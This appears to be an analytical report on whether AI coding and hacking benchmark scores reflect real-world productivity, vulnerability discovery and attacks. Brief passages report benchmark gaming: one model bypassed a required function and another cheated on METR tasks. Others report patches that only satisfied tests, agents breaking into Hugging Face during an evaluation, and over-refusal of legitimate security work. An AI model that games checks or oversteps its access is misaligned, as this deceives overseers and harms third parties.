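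The criteria go well beyond ordinary tests:

- The model has to write its own tests, and these must fail on the old code. A test that passes before the repair can't have detected the bug.
- Limits on files and changed lines catch solutions that alter more than they need to.
- An AI model adapts some hidden tests to the names the solution uses, so a sound repair doesn't fail over the name of a function.
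- Another AI judge reads the code for style and design.

In one task, the model has to add a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same for now, so a test of the program's output would pass the solution. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will reach the file. The solution therefore scores zero, because it breaks a "blocker", a requirement that a solution must meet to score at all.

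Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the main score for that version is an average of five runs on the 100 hardest tasks, with zeros for runs that looked up a solution. In October 2026, Cognition released version 2.0 and published scores for both:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
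| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must clear every blocker, because a solution that clears them all can still lose points for style. Its 45.5% score is therefore not the share of solutions that maintainers would merge. Nor is it the success rate on everyday work, because Cognition chose difficult tasks. On the benchmark's first version, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

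Version 2.0 has larger tasks as well as stricter grading. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and there are 43% more blockers, so nobody can tell how much of each model's drop comes from task size and how much from grading. The six models in the table were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but are 28 points apart on version 2.0, because the weaker models lost far more than the top two. The order of the top two is still uncertain, since chance could easily produce a gap of one to three points on about 100 tasks.

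Some of the new criteria test thoroughness. If a request describes a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the model has to fix both. The SWE-bench Verified task sympy-18199 was unfair for a similar reason, because its tests covered two problems that the model hadn't been told about. Cognition argues that a careful programmer could infer its requirements from the request and the existing code. Whether that is true of every task is a matter of judgement, and outsiders can't check because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

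The benchmark's standard may also be higher than that of real projects. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's reviewers found cases the original had missed. Some of those merged changes would presumably fail the benchmark. A published score for them would show how strict the grading is, as the 68% does in METR's study. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, and benefits if customers believe that writing good code is still unsolved.

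### Private company code

Most of these tasks still come from open-source projects, whose code is public and often tidier than a company's own. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. In one, a billing service has stopped charging tax. Some of its business customers set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service and some collect no tax, and certain buyers are always exempt. The model has to repair the invoices, keep going when the tax service rejects an address, and report each settled sale to that service.

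Each model had eight attempts at each task, usually in its developer's harness. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol was last of the eight models with 16.2%.

The benchmark has ten tasks, so each is worth ten points. The standard error of Fable 5.1's score is roughly 12 to 15 points, however many times the model attempts the same tasks. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra is four attempts out of 80, or five points. The ranking is therefore close to worthless, but the low scores of all the models are harder to dismiss. They fit an earlier result from SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-5 did much worse on start-ups' private code than on public code.

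Specific Labs also has products to sell, and it chose the tasks. Ten other tasks from the same companies might have produced scores of 20% or 60%.

### From more code to more software

A model that writes good code won't necessarily make a team faster. Experienced open-source developers tested by METR in early 2025 took 19% longer with AI than without it, although the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Later field studies with newer tools found large gains.

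*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting up their work to meet the target.

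To estimate AI's share of this increase, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, relative to coworkers in the same month. By their preferred estimate, developers' own use of AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and some of it may also have come from AI, so AI's total effect on output was between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even that range is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

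Adopting AI also raised output unevenly, by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the increase wasn't statistically significant. AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which reviewers had considered large advances. This is weak evidence that better models didn't help, because only 36 developers at the company still worked without AI after Opus 4.6.

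The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes didn't rise, which is reassuring but doesn't show that quality held up. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change, and people were reviewing less. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The results from He and colleagues rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but not a slow build-up of code that is hard to maintain.

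Other projects may not have cut back on review as much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public repositories for AI software and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 points. The difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few very active contributors accounted for it.

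Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed output further down the line. They matched AI users among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Then they measured the effects of autocomplete, of agents that work alongside a developer, and of agents that work alone. These are the combined effects of all three:

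| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits led to a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor substitute for that effort.

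For a single stage with equal weights on code X and human effort H, both starting at 1, that elasticity gives

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but in this model a better coding score adds little to output once people are the bottleneck.

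Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four large app stores since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them.

The number of releases may understate the gain, since one release can contain more improvements than before. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

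### METR's time horizon

A percentage on a benchmark doesn't show how large a job a model can handle. METR tries to measure this in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, to find out how long each one takes. Each model then gets six attempts per task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

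chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where t is how long the task takes a person and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon. At t = H, the chance of success is 50%.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do 12 hours of an employee's normal work, because the people METR times are new to the code and take longer than someone who knows it. The tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, and METR has found that models do worse on messier ones.

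Even on METR's own tasks, success depends on more than how long a task takes people. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

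| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 2.5 times as long as Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon is only 1.4 times as long. The 80% comparison matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

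METR's test has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. In May 2026, METR gave Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the test's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder. With so few long tasks, the results depend more on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR couldn't determine a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. As of early October, METR had logged no further updates to its list.

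### Why a near-ceiling score can't be turned into hours

Since METR's measurements take weeks, some people estimate horizons from benchmark scores instead. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one such estimate, based on SWE-bench Verified, put the 50% horizon at 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The method took the slope of the curve from METR's results, estimated task lengths from when programmers had saved their changes, and calculated the horizon that would produce each score.

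The author had doubts about the method, because the benchmark seemed to saturate well below 100% at an unknown point, in which case the horizons "could really be anything". A simpler version shows why. Suppose every task takes a person half an hour, b is 1, and even a perfect model could reach only some ceiling c. A score of p then implies a horizon of half an hour times p/(c − p):

| Assumed ceiling | Opus 4.6 (80.8%) | Mythos Preview (93.9%) |
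|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 97% | 2.5 hours | 15.1 hours |
| 95% | 2.8 hours | 42.7 hours |
| 83.6% | 14.4 hours | no answer |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 95% adds less than an hour to the result for Opus 4.6 but 35 hours to the result for Mythos Preview. When a model scores near the ceiling, the result depends almost entirely on the few tasks it fails, and those tasks may be faulty. OpenAI's audit implies a ceiling of 83.6%, at which the formula has no solution for Mythos Preview because the model's score is too high. Any answers the model remembered or looked up would distort the result further.

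The tasks are also too short to test an estimate of 34 hours. Most would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and almost none are long, so the estimate comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

Other comparisons suggested that the conversion was unreliable. Going from 6 to 34.4 hours in the 61 days between the two models' announcements would mean a doubling every 24 days, while METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. The conversion also put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 11 hours, but a rough estimate from its gain on SWE-bench Pro gave 2.5 to 4 hours. For Opus 4.6, METR's own figure is twice the converted one, although its confidence interval includes both.

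### When scores understate usefulness

Tests can also make models look less useful than they are. By early 2026, the top scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising, although developers' tools were improving a great deal. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress in 2025 came from harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's time horizons miss this progress because METR doesn't test those harnesses. METR lists both among the harnesses it can use, so the objection may be too strong. But a test that runs every model in the same simple harness would miss this kind of progress.

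Data from the company that He and colleagues studied give some support to this view. Output per developer rose steeply there in early 2026, when the top SWE-bench Verified scores had stalled. Better models and tools are a likely cause, though the study can't separate their effect from that of other changes at the company in those months.

Epoch AI found signs of large productivity gains at OpenAI. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's changes would have taken the engineer more than 24 hours, according to the estimates. The estimates come from AI models and measure effort rather than value, and Codex's developers know coding agents unusually well.

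Most benchmarks also give a model no human feedback, while developers can point out a mistake and ask for another attempt. A model that gets half its changes right the first time can save a lot of work if checking a change is much quicker than writing it. But someone still has to check the changes, and at the company in He and colleagues' study, pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

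## What hacking scores say about attacks and defence on real systems

If a model is as good at hacking as its scores suggest, its users should find many more flaws in real software, and attackers who get hold of it should break into more systems. By late 2026 there was a lot of evidence that users were finding many more flaws, but little evidence of more break-ins.

### Better models or more searching

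Epoch AI counted serious flaws at 21 well-known organisations, many of which had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. It included only CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of known flaws) rated high or critical. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The final figures will probably be higher, because flaws can take a while to reach the catalogue.

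Either a better model or more searching with an older one could produce such a rise. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free model use to Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme for defenders, Daybreak. The May figure would look the same if the organisations had searched 3.6 times as much code with an older model and each search had been as productive as before. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give both models the same code and budget, then have people check the reports without knowing which model wrote them.

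CVE counts also depend on how companies record bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that three CVEs covered the 316 internally found bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Some browser makers don't create CVEs for bugs they find themselves. A rise in one company's count is therefore more informative than a comparison between companies, as long as the company hasn't changed how it assigns CVEs.

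Glasswing partners' own reports are mostly favourable. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Both Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare said that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. That fits the benchmark results, where the model's clearest advance was in building exploits. But the partners received free access, chose what to publish, and did not report testing an older model with the same effort.

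### Firefox and curl

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 of them, all fixed in one release, and rated 180 of those as high severity. Some of the bugs had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

Mozilla's figures can be used to roughly separate the model's effect from that of the extra searching. Mythos Preview found about another 37 of the 423 bugs, and Mozilla fixed those in other releases. The remaining 115 or so came from other models, older techniques and outside reports, and they amount to four to six times the monthly total for 2025. So fixes would have risen sharply even without Mythos Preview, though by much less.

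Monthly fixes had already reached 60 to 70 in February and March, before Mozilla announced any results from Mythos Preview. Mozilla had built a harness that let Claude Opus 4.6 write and run test cases to check suspected bugs, with many copies searching different files at once. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla added it to this existing system. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better harness for the results.

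The results were quite different for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's lead developer, the project never got direct access to Mythos Preview. Someone else ran the scan and sent a report in May that listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. The curl team accepted one, of low severity, classed three as false positives and considered the other an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts all four that the team didn't accept as false positives.

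The developer concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, but also said that AI tools in general find flaws far better than traditional code analysers. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. One scan of such a heavily checked project is weak evidence of how the model would do on ordinary software. It is better evidence that older tools could already find much of what Mythos Preview could.

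Nor did the May scan show that curl had almost no flaws left. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, though some of those date from before May. That month Anthropic scanned curl again with its new OSS Scanner service, and daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the results:

| curl team's verdict | Mythos Preview scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities claimed | 5 | 45 |
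| Confirmed, all low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs, or wrong | 3 | 4 |

In November, 91% of the reports described a real problem, but only 11% described what curl considers a vulnerability. The project had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. An accuracy rate for AI-found flaws is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether ordinary bugs count as correct reports.

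AI bug reports have become much more accurate. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) links rising CyberGym scores to better reports. The curl project also says that reports of invented flaws have almost disappeared since spring 2026, but its main maintainers are now overloaded by the number of accurate ones.

### From found to fixed

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses the ledger as it stood in early November. The table also includes the number of reported flaws from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

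| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Made public in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Of the 5,083 flaws that were either fixed or reported and awaiting a fix, 4.3% were fixed. The fixes are 0.6% of all findings, but that percentage understates the repair rate because most findings are candidates that nobody has checked. In October, Anthropic said that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 found by then.

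That rate is still low, and it was falling. In September, the ledger listed 202 fixes among 26,153 findings (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Over the next two months, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

However, the ledger leaves out much of what Glasswing achieved. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Mozilla made 271 fixes in a single Firefox release, more than the ledger's entire total. Mozilla had its own system for sorting reports and over 100 people contributing code, whereas many open-source projects have only a few volunteers.

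A trial in the UK government also suggests that repair goes better when an organisation searches its own systems. *When AI leaves the lab* reports 407 findings, some of them already known. The departments repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

Models are less good at writing the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious, complicated flaws. A repair succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often repaired only some of the faulty code, or added checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The study covered only six difficult flaws, so its results may not apply to simple ones. The curl team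 found some of Anthropic's suggested repairs almost exactly right, but most needed human work.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that finding flaws may worsen an organisation's security if it has no process for handling them, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. A high score for finding flaws may therefore be a poor guide to how much safer the software will become, because that also depends on having enough people to fix them.

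### How many flaws attackers exploit

By mid-November 2026, the public record contained more than 100,000 new security flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share of exploited flaws is less reassuring when the total number of flaws grows, because the number exploited grows too. For example, 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. If the share covers all the flaws recorded each year, attackers exploited about twice as many in 2026 as in 2025.

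The share could also hide a change in the kinds of flaws recorded. If AI adds thousands of trivial flaws that no attacker would bother with, the share should fall. If it stays level despite this, attackers may be exploiting more of the flaws that matter, or security companies may have become better at noticing exploitation. The figure for 2026 is also incomplete, because attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in autumn, and some attacks go unnoticed.

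The share is an even weaker measure of how much harm AI enables. An exploited flaw counts once, whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand. The share doesn't show whether they used AI, how quickly they struck, or how much damage they did. It also leaves out attacks that need no software flaw, such as those using stolen passwords.

The evidence so far is mildly encouraging for the flaws that Anthropic's models found. VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November, and attackers had exploited two of them. At an exploitation rate of 1.4%, the expected number would be about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 5% of the time. Many of these flaws may be minor or too recent for attackers to have used. Users may also have installed the patches in time, in which case the low number partly reflects successful defence.

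British officials hadn't seen attacks rise in step with discoveries either. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were releasing repairs at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the same was true in November, but that the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. The lack of a comparable rise is consistent with the high scores, because the strongest models had mostly been available to defenders or restricted by safeguards.

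Some attackers already use AI to build exploits. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. A single case doesn't show how common such attacks are.

### Flaws nobody knew about

A model can't have read in training about a flaw that nobody knew, so new flaws are stronger evidence of skill than a score on old ones. GPT-6 Astra found several during testing:

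- OpenAI reports that Astra discovered and used two unknown flaws while working on its internal version of ExploitBench.
- In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that broke out to the computer running it. It also combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.
- Irregular describes a new flaw in a widely used database system, which let Astra run its own code on the server. The latest release available at the time was among those affected.
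- On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them.

Such findings show what a model can do, but not how often it succeeds. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts or how much expert help its browser and operating system attacks took. Outsiders also can't check the details until the software's makers have released fixes, because publishing the details earlier would help attackers. Irregular's overall success rates are useful because they include the failures.

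OpenAI and Irregular also seem to disagree about hardened targets. OpenAI says Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system, while Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. They may have used different products, settings and budgets, or meant different things by "hardened". Until they publish more, it is safest to conclude that Astra can defeat some strong defences, without assuming it can do so reliably.

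That matters for OpenAI's decision to rate Astra's hacking abilities as "Critical". Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Two successful attacks are weak evidence that a model can exploit "many" systems, though OpenAI also relied on other tests. Constantin reports that AISI said its later results on Zero Energy supported the rating.

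Models have also compromised real systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

### The NCSC's reading of the December results

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But the NCSC also says the results aren't "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

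The NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic security standards. It adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks. That is an expert judgement rather than a result of the test, which had no defenders. Detecting an attack helps only if someone responds in time.

This is a reasonable reading of the evidence. The test network was better protected than many real ones, so weaker networks with similar systems are probably at risk too. The NCSC doesn't estimate how many, but it says any organisation relying on a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier should probably redo it.

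### From a score to a real attack

A high score on ExploitBench means that delays in installing patches have become more dangerous. The benchmark shows the model how each flaw was fixed. A real attacker is in much the same position once a software maker publishes a patch, and can attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours rather than days.

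How many attacks succeed depends on the defenders as well as the model. Suppose a model can exploit 40% of the flaws it tries, and 20% of its targets haven't installed the patch. The model will then break into 8% of its targets. If a new model can exploit 80% of flaws but only 5% of targets are still unpatched, it will break into 4%, so the success rate halves even though the benchmark score doubles. Defenders could reduce both success rates further by detecting attacks.

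A low success rate offers little protection if attempts are cheap and attackers can keep trying without getting caught. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for solving Zero Energy was $168. If attacks on real networks cost the same per attempt and only one in a hundred succeeded, each break-in would cost about $16,800, which could still be profitable for a criminal.

Safeguards limit what ordinary users can do with a model, but they also hinder defenders. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and account checks add protection, but a determined attacker can make many attempts. Defenders have complained that frontier models often refuse legitimate security work, so OpenAI made a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted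 new model*, 2026).

Defenders' advantage from restricted access is probably temporary. According to KBY Technologies, AISI's work suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the frontier. The NCSC therefore expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. Users can remove these models' safeguards, so scores measured with safeguards off will then describe the hacking ability available to almost any attacker.
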